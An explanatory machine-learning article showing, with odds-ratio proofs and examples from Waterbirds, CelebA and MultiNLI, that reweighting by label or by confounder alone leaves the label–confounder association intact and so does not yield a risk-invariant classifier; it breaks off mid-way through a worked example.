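# Why balancing classes or groups alone does not make a classifier invariant to a confounder

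## The label, the confounder and what invariance requires

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. In training, it picks up whatever in the input helps it predict the label, even if it is irrelevant to the task. Most photographs of cows show grass, for instance, so a classifier can label many of them correctly by recognising grass, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Machine-learning papers often use the term confounder for a factor like the background, which is correlated with the label in the training data but should not drive the prediction.

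A popular remedy is to balance the training data by reweighting or resampling the examples so that rare kinds count for more. Engineers can balance by the label, by the confounder, or by both jointly. Balancing on only one of them generally leaves the label and confounder associated, and the best possible predictor on the balanced data then still uses the confounder. The argument for this depends on the exact definitions of "balanced" and "invariant".

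### Birds and backgrounds

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The researchers combined photographs of birds with photographs of places, putting most landbirds in front of land and most waterbirds in front of water, roughly as in nature. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still uses the dataset, with waterbirds on land as its example of images that go against the dominant pattern.

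Write X for the image, Y for the label and Z for the confounder, here the background. The values of Y are the classes and the values of Z are the groups. One combination of the two, such as waterbirds on land, is a cell. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, give the number of training images in each cell:

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
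|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

The label Y and the confounder Z are independent when P(Y,Z) = P(Y)P(Z) for every combination of their values. In the Waterbirds dataset, they are strongly dependent. Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the images and water backgrounds 25.9%, so under independence about 6.0% of the images, or 288, would show waterbirds on water. The dataset has 1,057. Statisticians call this dependence marginal because it concerns Y and Z without conditioning on the image. It makes the background a very good clue to the label, since 85.2% of the images with water show a waterbird, compared with 1.6% of the images with land.

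When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on these data, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% in its worst cell. They found the same pattern in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the label is blond or dark hair and the confounder is gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. Average accuracy there was 94.8%, but accuracy in the worst cell was 41.1%.

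Each image contains core features and confounder features. The core features, such as the bird's bill, feet and build, indicate the label and do not depend on the background within a class. The confounder features, such as waves or tree trunks, reveal the background. The classifier receives only pixels, which are not marked as core or confounder.

In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of two other variables. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that machine-learning papers often use the word for the misleading feature itself, and recommends calling that feature a "shortcut" instead. Z is a confounder in the looser, machine-learning sense. Most of the theory assumes that the common cause is another variable, which is unobserved.

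### The basic causal graph

That setting is easy to draw, with an arrow for "influences":

- hidden cause U → label Y → core features
- hidden cause U → confounder Z → confounder features

The image X contains both sets of features. For ordinary wildlife photographs, U might be the site that the photographer visited, since a lake supplies ducks and water together. Y does not influence Z in this graph, nor Z influence Y; they go together only because of U. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, work with a graph of this form, and so do Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, for their basic case. Tasks of this kind are called anti-causal, because the classifier reasons backwards from the features to the label that produced them. (In causal tasks, such as judging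 how helpful a review is from its text, the features produce the label, and the analysis changes.)

The graph implies that the core features carry no information about the background within a class. Once we know that a bird is a duck, its feet look the same in front of trees or waves. The graph also implies that the confounder features carry no information about the bird within a background. Neither is true across the whole dataset, where webbed feet predict water because they indicate a waterbird, and waterbirds are mostly pictured against water.

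The graph is an assumption that suits some problems better than others. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, consider it plausible for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays with the patient's sex as Z, since the signs of pneumonia differ little between men and women. It would not suit detecting heart conditions from electrocardiograms with age as Z. The same condition produces very different traces in children and adults, so no feature of the trace depends on the label alone.

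### The balancing schemes, and two meanings of "group"

Four schemes matter for what follows:

- Class balancing reweights or resamples the examples by the label alone, so that all classes are equally frequent.
- Group balancing, in the strict sense, reweights or resamples by the confounder alone, so that all groups are equally frequent.
- Joint balancing gives each example the weight P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y,Z), which makes label and confounder independent while each class and each group keeps its original share.
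- Equal-cell balancing is the variant of joint balancing that gives every cell the same total weight.

In Waterbirds, class balancing gives each waterbird image about 3.3 times the weight of a landbird image, whatever the background. Group balancing gives each image with a water background about 2.9 times the weight of one with a land background, whatever the bird. Equal-cell balancing weights images by both bird and background, so a waterbird on land gets about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land.

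Published papers use the word "group" in two senses. In fairness research, a group is usually a value of Z, such as men. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023) use it that way in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*. In robustness research, a group is usually a cell, which is a combination of class and attribute, such as blond men. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) use this sense in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, as do Sagawa and colleagues and LaBonte and colleagues. Schrouff and colleagues use both senses on one page. They write that balancing groups gives a uniform distribution over Z, and a few lines later that joint balancing matches the sample sizes of "all (y,z) groups".

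The "group-balanced" data of LaBonte and colleagues contain equal numbers of examples from each cell. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) produces a "group-balanced" dataset by cutting every cell down to the size of the smallest. Both are equal-cell balancing, which removes the dependence between label and confounder. A finding in such a paper that "group balancing" works well is therefore not evidence that balancing on Z alone works.

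People balance on one variable rather than on Y and Z jointly mostly because it requires fewer labels, as Schrouff and colleagues note. A supervised dataset already includes Y, so class balancing needs no extra labels. Idrissi and colleagues describe labelling every example with Z as costly, and LaBonte and colleagues add that the relevant groups are often unknown in advance, or hard to annotate for reasons of money, privacy or fairness. Group balancing saves fewer labels, because anyone who trains a supervised classifier on examples labelled with Z also has Y and could balance jointly. It saves labels mainly at an earlier stage, for example when a team collects equal numbers of portraits of men and women before anyone has annotated hair colour.

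### Correlation shift and the test for invariance

Invariance is always defined with respect to a set of changes. Here, the relevant change is in how strongly the label and confounder are associated, with everything else fixed. Roh and colleagues introduced the term correlation shift for this change. They measure the association by Pearson's correlation coefficient between the label Y and the confounder Z, both binary, and define a shift as any difference in the coefficient between training and deployment. In the Waterbirds training set, the coefficient is about 0.87.

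Schrouff and colleagues use a definition that suits the algebra better. A correlation shift replaces P(Z|Y) by any other conditional distribution P′(Z|Y), and leaves P(Y) and P(X|Y,Z) alone:

P′(X,Y,Z) = P(X|Y,Z) P′(Z|Y) P(Y)

The two definitions agree in most cases, but not all. If bird type and background are independent and the share of water backgrounds rises from half to nine tenths in both classes, Pearson's coefficient stays at zero but P(Z|Y) changes, so this is a shift only under the second definition. Makar and colleagues use the same family of distributions in their own notation, and *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) studies shifts of this kind under the name "nuisance-varying family".

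Holding P(X|Y,Z) fixed means that a waterbird on land looks the same in training and in use, and only the frequency of such pictures changes. A new species or a new kind of shoreline falls outside this family of distributions. Holding P(Y) fixed prevents changes in class frequency from affecting the average error. Waterbirds may be harder to recognise than landbirds, and then any classifier's average error rises when waterbirds become more common, even if it ignores the background. Makar and D'Amour point out that one could also let P(Y) change, but would then have to define invariance through a reweighted risk.

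The risk of a predictor is its expected loss, for instance its error rate. A predictor is risk-invariant when its risk is the same on every distribution in the family. Nobody can check that by trying all of them, but there is no need to. Let r(y,z) be the expected loss within the cell Y = y, Z = z. This number depends only on the predictor and on P(X|Y,Z), so it is the same throughout the family. The risk on any member is a weighted average of the cell risks:

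R(P′) = Σ_y P(y) Σ_z P′(z|y) r(y,z)

Makar and D'Amour use this decomposition to show one direction of the test. If r(y,z) takes the same value r(y) for every z, the inner sum is r(y) for any P′(z|y), and the risk is constant. For the other direction, suppose we start from any distribution in the family and, within class y alone, move a share δ of the examples from background z to background z′. The risk changes by δ P(y) [r(y,z′) − r(y,z)]. This change must be zero for a risk-invariant predictor, so the two cell risks must be equal for every class with P(y) > 0. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the argument does not need extreme shifts, such as moving every waterbird to a land background.

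**A predictor is risk-invariant under correlation shift exactly when, within each class, its risk is the same for every value of the confounder Z.** Any predictor that uses only core features meets this condition, because those features do not depend on Z within a class.

The table illustrates the test with invented error rates, in percent, for three classifiers. It gives the rate in each cell and then the overall rate, using the class frequencies of Waterbirds. "Matched" is the share of birds in each class that appear on their usual background, which is 95% in the training data.

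| Classifier | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Overall, 95% matched | Overall, 50% matched | Overall, 5% matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 40 | 5 | 3.1 | 13.3 | 23.5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.1 |

Of A, B and C, only B is invariant. A performs much better than B on the training distribution, so ordinary training does not favor B.

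Makar and D'Amour ran a version of this comparison on real chest X-rays. They selected the training data so that 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. They then built six test sets with the same rate of pneumonia, setting both 90% shares to values from 10% to 95%. An ordinary network performed best when the test mixture matched the training mixture, and its performance fell quickly as the two diverged.

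Comparing overall risk on only two test sets can mislead, because changes in the two classes may cancel. Classifier A has an error of 13.3% on a test set where 50% of backgrounds match the bird's class. Its error is still 13.3% when the share of water backgrounds rises to 60% among landbirds and 68% among waterbirds. The cell risks, which measure error separately for each combination of class and background, show that the classifier depends on the background.

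The risk r(y,z) in each cell does have to be measurable. Makar and colleagues assume overlap, which for two binary variables means that every cell must occur in the training data, because the risk in an empty cell can't be estimated. In a small cell it can be estimated, but less precisely. The CelebA test set contains 180 blond men, so if a classifier's true accuracy on them is 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points. The risks will never be exactly equal in practice, so it makes more sense to ask how much they differ. By the decomposition, the difference between the highest and lowest risk in the family is the sum over classes of P(y) times the gap between the largest and smallest r(y,z) in that class. This difference is 22.7 points for A, 3.6 for C and zero for B.

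### Worst-group accuracy, equalized odds and equal risk in each group

Most experiments on balancing report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the cell where the model does worst. This is related to invariance, but a model can have either one without the other. Classifier C has a worst-group accuracy of 95% but is not invariant, while B is invariant and reaches only 88%. C also has lower error than B under every correlation shift, because C's error in its worst cell is lower than B's in its best. A program that calls every bird a landbird is perfectly invariant, but it has 23.2% error on every mixture and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Invariance is a constraint, and the goal is to find the predictor with the lowest risk among those that satisfy it, which Makar and colleagues call the optimal risk-invariant predictor.

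Very high worst-group accuracy guarantees approximate invariance, but the converse does not hold. If no cell has an error rate above 5%, the overall error stays between 0 and 5% under every correlation shift. The guarantee is weak at the levels that experiments on these datasets usually report. With a worst-group accuracy of 80%, the overall error can still change by up to 20 points.

Equalized odds, a criterion from fairness research, comes much closer to risk invariance. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates across the two groups. For a yes-or-no label, with the error rate as the loss, these rates determine the risk in each cell, so equalized odds is the same condition as risk invariance.

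Separation and risk invariance differ when the classifier outputs probabilities. Separation requires the whole distribution of outputs within a class to be the same for every value of Z. Makar and D'Amour prove that it implies risk invariance, but risk invariance does not imply separation. For example, a model could give every waterbird on water a probability of 0.8 of being a waterbird, while on land it gives half of them 0.64 and the other half 1. The average logarithmic loss is identical in the two cells, so this class passes the cell-risk test even though the outputs depend on the background. People also measure equalized odds by the average output in each cell, and that version does not guarantee risk invariance. If the model gave 0.6 instead of 0.64, the average output would be 0.8 on both backgrounds, but the average loss would be higher on land (0.26 against 0.22).

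Equal overall risk in each group is a separate requirement, which an invariant predictor can fail to meet. The risk in group z is Σ_y P(y|z) r(y,z), where the weights P(y|z) are the group's class mix. In the Waterbirds training data, 98.4% of images with land show landbirds, and classifier B's error on images with land is 6.1%. Waterbirds make up 85.2% of images with water, where B's error is 11.1%. B treats the two backgrounds exactly alike, but its overall error is higher on water because it makes more errors on waterbirds, and most of them are on water.

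For two classes and an invariant predictor, the difference in risk between two groups is the difference in their share of class 1 multiplied by r(1) − r(0), where r(y) is the risk on class y. It is zero only when the groups have the same class mix or the risk is the same for both classes. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) likewise concludes that, under equalized odds with unequal class mixes, equal accuracy requires the false positive rate to equal the false negative rate. In an example from *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024), two groups have identical error rates within each class, but one has a lower accuracy, 0.71, because it contains fewer positives and therefore produces more false positives.

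This distinction matters for training methods that look for invariance by comparing groups. V-REx, for example, penalises the variance of the risk across subsets of the training data, so it penalises a predictor like B whenever the subsets have different class mixes. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) analyse methods that split the data into such subsets automatically. They prove that if label proportions differ between subsets, a predictor that satisfies the usual invariance constraint across them cannot also be independent of the confounder given the label. Label proportions differed in this way when an existing method split MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. One subset had 2.87 examples of the first label for each example of the second, and another had 0.17.

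## What balancing one variable does to the association between label and confounder

Class balancing gives every blond person in CelebA the same extra weight, so men make up 5.7% of the blond portraits both before and after. They also remain 48.3% of the other portraits. Hair colour and gender would be independent only if these two percentages were equal, and class balancing cannot make them equal because it does not change P(Z|Y), the mix of confounder values within each class. Group balancing does not change P(Y|Z), so 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond however much weight the men receive.

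### Rows, columns and the odds ratio

Suppose we arrange the data in a table of counts with one row for each class and one column for each group. Class balancing multiplies each row by its own constant, and group balancing multiplies each column by its own constant. In a two-by-two table, neither operation changes the odds ratio, a measure of association equal to the product of the two diagonal cells divided by the product of the other two. The odds ratio is 1 exactly when class and group are independent.

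Idrissi and colleagues count 22,880 women and 1,387 men among the blond portraits in CelebA, so the odds that a blond person is a woman are 16.5 to 1. The other portraits show 71,629 women and 66,874 men, or odds of 1.07 to 1. The odds ratio is 16.5 divided by 1.07, or about 15.4.

Now multiply row y by a weight a(y) and column z by a weight b(z). If p(y,z) is the original share of each cell, the new odds ratio is

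ω′ = [a(1)b(1)p(1,1) × a(0)b(0)p(0,0)] / [a(1)b(0)p(1,0) × a(0)b(1)p(0,1)]

Each of the four weights appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they all cancel and ω′ = ω. Rescaling the cells to sum to one again doesn't change ω′, because the scaling constant appears twice in the numerator and twice in the denominator. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) gives the same cancellation and traces the property to a 1912 paper by the statistician Udny Yule.

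Yule wanted to compare how vaccination related to recovery among smallpox patients in different hospitals. The hospitals' tables were hard to compare because their row and column totals differed so much. To show the association more clearly, he proposed multiplying rows and columns by suitable factors until every table had uniform totals. Geenens (2019) applies this method to Yule's data in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors* and finds an association of similar strength in all three tables, slightly weaker in Leicester than in Sheffield and weaker again in Homerton and Fulham.

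Epidemiologists rely on the same property in case-control studies. They recruit people with a disease and people without it, in whatever numbers they choose, and compare how many in each set had an earlier exposure. For a rare disease, this amounts to class balancing. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) notes that the use of such studies to measure the strength of an association is generally attributed to a 1951 paper by Cornfield. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) explains that studies that sample by outcome can recover the conditional odds ratio, but not the average risk difference or average risk ratio.

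In the original CelebA data, a woman is 11.9 times as likely as a man to be blond. Balancing the classes reduces this to 6.1 times but leaves the odds ratio at 15.4. *Asymptotic inference for semiparametric association models* (2009) proves that large-sample inference about the odds ratio is the same whichever of the two variables determines the sampling. This property is useful for measuring an association, but it makes the association hard to remove by resampling on either variable alone.

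The converse also holds when no cell is empty. Lin (2026) shows in *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation* that any two such tables with the same odds ratio differ only by row and column weights. Row and column weights can therefore give the classes and groups any positive shares, but they cannot change the odds ratio.

### CelebA before and after balancing

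The table below shows how class balancing and group balancing change the CelebA counts. The last column shows the effect of alternating between the two until hair colour and gender are each split evenly.

| | Original | Class-balanced | Group-balanced | Both balanced in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 14.1% | 47.1% | 12.1% | 39.8% |
| Blond men | 0.9% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 10.2% |
| Women who are not blond | 44.0% | 25.9% | 37.9% | 10.2% |
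| Men who are not blond | 41.1% | 24.1% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| All blond people | 14.9% | 50.0% | 13.1% | 50.0% |
| All men | 41.9% | 27.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Odds ratio | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Best accuracy without knowing gender | 85.1% | 50.0% | 86.9% | 50.0% |
| Best accuracy from gender alone | 85.1% | 71.3% | 86.9% | 79.7% |

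Class balancing makes gender more useful for predicting hair colour. In the original data, the best guess is "not blond" for both women and men, so knowing a person's gender doesn't help. In the class-balanced data, 64.6% of the women and 10.6% of the men are blond. Guessing "blond" for women and "not blond" for men is therefore right 71.3% of the time, compared with 50% without knowing gender. Training on the balanced data can thus still favour a classifier that recognises gender in a portrait and uses it to predict hair colour.

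Accuracy is a coarse measure here, since knowing gender does not improve it in the original data. Mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, is more sensitive. In the original data, hair colour has only 0.61 bits of uncertainty because most people are not blond, and knowing gender removes 0.08 bits. After class balancing, hair colour has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing gender removes 0.18 bits.

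This increase is common when one class starts out rare, but it does not always happen. For a fixed P(Z|Y), mutual information is highest at a particular class mix, which may not be exactly even. If the classes already have such an uneven mix, balancing them lowers the mutual information slightly. Group balancing hardly changes mutual information in CelebA, where the original split between men and women was not far from even.

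Whether class balancing strengthens the association depends on how one measures it. In CelebA, class balancing cuts the risk ratio by about half, raises the Pearson correlation by about half and leaves the odds ratio unchanged. *Measuring Dependence between Events* points out that a measure unaffected by row and column weights cannot also be proportional to the covariance. Class balancing in CelebA is thus a correlation shift by the definition of Roh and colleagues, but not by that of Schrouff and colleagues, because P(Z|Y) stays fixed. However, a table that shows independence by one of these measures shows it by all of them, and neither class balancing nor group balancing can make a dependent table independent.

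Subsampling has the same effect as reweighting, apart from random variation. Balancing the classes in CelebA by subsampling would mean discarding 114,236 randomly chosen portraits of people who are not blond. On average, this would leave 12,550 women and 11,717 men in that class, the same proportions as before. Random sampling would typically change the odds ratio by about 1%, and is as likely to strengthen the association as to weaken it.

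### The proof for any number of classes and groups

The argument does not depend on there being two classes and two groups. Suppose that each example gets a positive weight a(y)b(z), the product of a factor for its class and a factor for its group. Class balancing is the case where every b(z) is 1, and group balancing is the case where every a(y) is 1. The weighted distribution is

Q(y,z) = a(y) b(z) P(y,z) / C

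where C is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that the weighting worked, so that Y and Z are independent under Q and Q(y,z) = Q(y)Q(z). Solving for the original distribution gives

P(y,z) = [C Q(y)/a(y)] × [Q(z)/b(z)] = f(y) g(z)

This is a function of y alone times a function of z alone. Let F be the sum of f over all classes and G the sum of g over all groups. Summing over z gives P(y) = f(y)G, and summing over y gives P(z) = F g(z). The sum over both is FG, which must be 1 because P is a probability distribution. Therefore

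P(y)P(z) = f(y)g(z) FG = P(y,z)

and Y and Z were independent before anyone applied the weights. **Weights that are a product of a class factor and a group factor can make label and confounder independent only if they already were.**

The proof divides by the weights, so it does not cover weights of zero, which delete whole classes. Deleting classes until the rest all have the same P(Z|Y) would remove the dependence, but the classifier would have no examples of the deleted classes to learn from.

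In a table larger than 2×2, a single odds ratio doesn't describe the whole association. Instead, we can pick a reference class and a reference group, and compute an odds ratio for each pairing of another class with another group. With R classes and S groups, this gives (R−1)(S−1) odds ratios. *Identifying treatment effects on categorical outcomes in IV models* (2025) describes this matrix as exactly the information about association that remains when the row and column totals are free to vary. Class and group weights don't change any of these odds ratios.

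The classes in MultiNLI (MNLI), a collection of sentence pairs, are already balanced. The label indicates whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither, and each class has almost exactly a third of the 206,175 training pairs. The confounder is whether the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". According to counts by Idrissi and colleagues, one of these words appears in 16.3% of the contradictions, 2.2% of the entailments and 2.9% of the neutral pairs. The odds of a negation word are therefore 8.6 times as high in contradictions as in entailments, and 1.3 times as high in neutral pairs as in entailments. Balancing the classes further would barely change this association, and 76.1% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions.

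The overall odds ratio between label and confounder can change when engineers also balance on a third variable, such as age. *Zero patterns in multi-way binary contingency tables with uniform margins* (2025) shows that separate weights for each of three variables preserve the conditional odds ratios, but not in general the marginal ones. In CelebA, the odds ratio between hair colour and gender would stay the same within each age band. The odds ratio for all ages together could change, because the weights alter how much each combination of hair colour, gender and age counts towards the total. It could even reach 1 by coincidence while the association within every age band stayed unchanged.

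### Balancing the classes and the groups in turn

Balancing both variables, one after the other, requires repeating the two steps, because balancing the groups disturbs the balance of the classes. In CelebA, class balancing brings the share of blond people to 50%, but balancing men and women afterwards lowers it to 37.6%. After a second round of both steps it is 45.8%, and further rounds bring it as close to 50% as desired. Statisticians call this procedure iterative proportional fitting and use it to adjust survey data to known population totals.

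The procedure gives both variables uniform marginals, but it does not make them independent. Each round multiplies the rows and columns by more constants, so the final weight of an example is still a class factor times a group factor, and the proof above applies. For two-by-two tables, Lin and Geenens both give the end result as a formula. If the odds ratio is ω, each of the two diagonal cells ends with a share of

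√ω / [2(1 + √ω)]

The diagonal therefore makes up √ω/(1+√ω) of the data. In CelebA, ω is 15.4 and √ω is 3.92, so blond women and non-blond men make up 79.7% of the balanced data, and guessing hair colour from gender is right 79.7% of the time. Hair colour and gender are each split evenly, but gender predicts hair colour better than it did after class balancing alone.

In fact, of all two-by-two tables with a given odds ratio, the one with uniform marginals has the strongest Pearson correlation. To see this for a positive association, let s be the square root of p(1,1)p(0,0) and t the square root of p(1,0)p(0,1). The correlation is s² − t² divided by the square root of the product of the two row totals and the two column totals. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the row totals is at least (s+t)², and so is the product of the column totals. The correlation is therefore at most

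(s² − t²)/(s+t)² = (s−t)/(s+t) = (√ω − 1)/(√ω + 1)

Yule proposed this coefficient in 1912, and Geenens shows that it is the Pearson correlation of the table with uniform marginals. For CelebA, it is 0.59. Balancing both variables separately thus gives the highest correlation that class and group weights can produce.

Waterbirds reaches almost the same state after class balancing alone. About 95% of the birds in each class appear on their usual background, so giving the classes equal weight also splits the backgrounds almost evenly, with water behind 49.98% of the weighted images. Checking only the totals for birds and for backgrounds would miss the association that remains between them. The odds ratio is 359, and the background alone still identifies the type of bird 95% of the time.

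The problem is worse when a cell is empty, because reweighting cannot add examples to it. If CelebA contained no blond men, alternating between the two steps would shift more and more weight onto blond women and non-blond men. In the limit described by Geenens, each of those cells would have half the weight, and gender would predict hair colour perfectly.

Weights can remove the dependence only if they include a factor that depends on the combination of class and group. Balancing both variables in turn multiplies each blond man's weight by about 12 and each blond woman's by about 2.8. The ratio between these weights, 4.2, comes from the group factors alone, so it is the same for men and women who are not blond. Joint balancing can instead raise the weight of men among blond people and lower it among everyone else.

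### Balancing one variable can unbalance the other

Class balancing in CelebA also worsens the gender imbalance, reducing the share of men from 41.9% to 27.0%. Schrouff and colleagues give a condition for when this happens, and its derivation is short.

Let Y and Z both be binary, let p = P(Y=1), and let z₁ and z₀ be the shares of Z=1 in classes 1 and 0. Before balancing, the overall share of Z=1 is

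m = p z₁ + (1−p) z₀

Class balancing replaces p by one half and leaves z₁ and z₀ unchanged, so the new share is m′ = (z₁ + z₀)/2. Subtracting gives

m′ − m = (½ − p)(z₁ − z₀)

If this change has the same sign as m − ½, the share of Z=1 moves farther from one half. This is Proposition A.1 of Schrouff and colleagues, in slightly different notation. It means that balancing the classes makes the groups less balanced if the larger group is overrepresented in the rarer class. In CelebA, 94.3% of blond people are women, compared with 51.7% of everyone else. Blond is the rarer class and women are the larger group, so giving blond people more weight makes women a larger majority.

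The paper's own example starts with perfectly balanced groups. A quarter of the examples have Y=1, and all of these have Z=1. Of the examples with Y=0, one third have Z=1. The overall share of Z=1 is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓, which is exactly one half. After class balancing it is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓, or two thirds. (The appendix gives the new share as one third in one place, but its proof correctly puts the distance from one half at one sixth. The proof also has a sign error in an intermediate step, which does not affect the proposition.)

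This example falls outside the proposition because m − ½ is zero and has no sign to match, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Class balancing can also overshoot. If 10% of examples have Y=1, and Z=1 holds for 90% of those and 40% of the rest, the share of Z=1 starts at 45%. Balancing the classes raises it past 50% to 65%.

Schrouff and colleagues also limit the size of the effect. The distance of the confounder's share from one half can change by at most

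|p − ½| × |z₁ − z₀|

The change is therefore small if the classes were already nearly balanced or if the confounder is only weakly related to the label. In CelebA the bound is 14.9 percentage points, and the actual change equals it, as always happens when the share stays on the same side of one half.

Balancing the label Y can make the confounder Z either more or less evenly distributed. In a simulation by Schrouff and colleagues, a common cause made Y and Z positively correlated, and about 68% of the examples had Y=1. Balancing Y brought Z closer to an even split when Z=1 was the more common value, but made Z more uneven when Z=1 was the rarer value. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments, balancing the label makes the confounder more even. The label is whether a comment is toxic, and the confounder is whether it mentions an identity such as a gender or religion. According to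 counts by Idrissi and colleagues, 58.3% of toxic comments and 37.9% of the others mention an identity. Toxic comments are rare, so giving them more weight raises the overall share with identity mentions from 40.2% to 48.1%. The odds ratio between toxicity and identity mentions is 2.3 both before and after balancing.

The same algebra applies to group balancing with the two variables swapped. In CelebA, balancing men and women reduces the share of blond people from 14.9% to 13.1%, because it gives more weight to men, who are rarely blond. The effect is much larger in MultiNLI, where only 7.1% of the pairs contain a negation word. Giving those pairs half the total weight raises the share of contradictions from 33% to 53%, so the classes, which were balanced before, no longer are.

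How evenly the confounder is split does not determine whether it depends on the label. The two can be independent when 90% of the examples belong to one group, and strongly dependent when the groups are equal in size, as in class-balanced Waterbirds. Proposition A.1 describes an additional problem with class balancing, that a group already in the minority may count for even less in training, so it does not explain why class balancing fails to produce invariance.

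Schrouff and colleagues present the proposition as a formal version of an observation in *Fair class balancing* (Yan, Kao and Ferrara, 2020) that common balancing techniques made unfairness worse in real-world data. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies, 2021) gives a more detailed example using the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 24% of the people do. Men make up 86% of the high earners and 60% of the others, so class balancing raises the share of men from about 66% to 73% but leaves the odds ratio between sex and income at about 4.1.

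Chakraborty and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the original data and on four class-balanced versions. Two used random under- or oversampling. The other two used variants of SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones, so it preserves the proportions within a class only approximately. All four versions raised the share of high earners that the model detected, from 42% to between 70% and 74%. But the gap in this detection rate between the privileged and unprivileged groups grew from 24 percentage points to between 34 and 37.

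The paper's conclusion that all four techniques damage fairness is too strong for its results. Three of the techniques scored better than the original data on the average odds difference, one of the paper's four fairness measures. That measure averages the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. The gap in true positive rates is more relevant to invariance, because a risk-invariant classifier must have the same error rate for men and women among high earners.

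## How the remaining association enters the predictor

Balancing the classes or the groups leaves the odds ratio between label and confounder unchanged, so the confounder remains evidence about the label. Under the basic anti-causal graph, Bayes' rule gives the confounder's exact weight in the best possible predictor.

### The three terms of the log-odds

Write C for the core features of an image and S for its confounder features. Within a class, C and S are independent, so the probability of class y given the image is proportional to

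P(y) × P(C|y) × P(S|y)

Dividing this expression for class 1 by the one for class 0 and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds:

log [P(1|X)/P(0|X)] = log [P(C|1)/P(C|0)] + log [P(S|1)/P(S|0)] + log [P(1)/P(0)]

In the Waterbirds case, the first term is the evidence from the bird and the second is the evidence from the background. The third is the class prior, which depends only on how common each class is. The Bayes predictor, which has the lowest possible expected loss, outputs the probability that corresponds to the sum. If the loss is the error rate, the Bayes predictor predicts class 1 whenever the sum is positive.

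*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves an equivalent formula for what it calls stable and unstable features. The formula adds the log-odds given the stable features to the log-odds given the unstable ones, then subtracts the prior log-odds once, because both terms include it.

If the background is plainly visible, S reveals Z and the second term becomes log [P(z|1)/P(z|0)]. Now suppose we move the same bird from background 0 to background 1. The core term and the prior stay the same, so the log-odds change by

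log [P(Z=1|Y=1)/P(Z=1|Y=0)] − log [P(Z=0|Y=1)/P(Z=0|Y=0)] = log ω

where ω is the odds ratio between label and confounder. **Changing a visible background multiplies the predicted odds by the odds ratio, and no class or group weights can alter that factor.** In Waterbirds the factor is 359. In CelebA, if the graph holds and gender is visible, a woman's odds of being blond are 15.4 times those of a man whose hair looks the same.

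### A worked example

We can follow every step in a smaller, invented dataset where a quarter of the birds are waterbirds (Y=1). The only core feature is whether the feet look webbed, which matches the label for 80% of the birds in each class. The background is plainly visible and matches the label for 90% of the birds in each class, so the odds ratio between background and label is 9 × 9 = 81.

The prior odds of a waterbird are 1 to 3. Webbed feet multiply these odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and other feet divide them by 4. A water background multiplies the odds by 9, and a land background divides them by 9. *Complexity Matters* (2024) derives the logarithm of this last factor for a model that sees only the confounder. If the confounder matches the label with probability λ, the optimal output is ±log [λ/(1−λ)], which is ±log 9 here.

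A bird with webbed feet on water thus has odds of 4 × 9 × 1/3 = 12 of being a waterbird, or a probability of 92.3%. The table gives the Bayes predictor's probability of a waterbird for each kind of image on each version of the data.

| Feet | Background | Unbalanced | Group-balanced | Class-balanced | Jointly balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed | Water | 92.3% | 92.3% | 97.3% | 57.1% |
| Not webbed | Water | 42.9% | 42.9% | 69.2% | 7.7% |
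| Webbed | Land | 12.9% | 12.9% | 30.8% | 57.1% |
| Not webbed | Land | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% | 7.7% |

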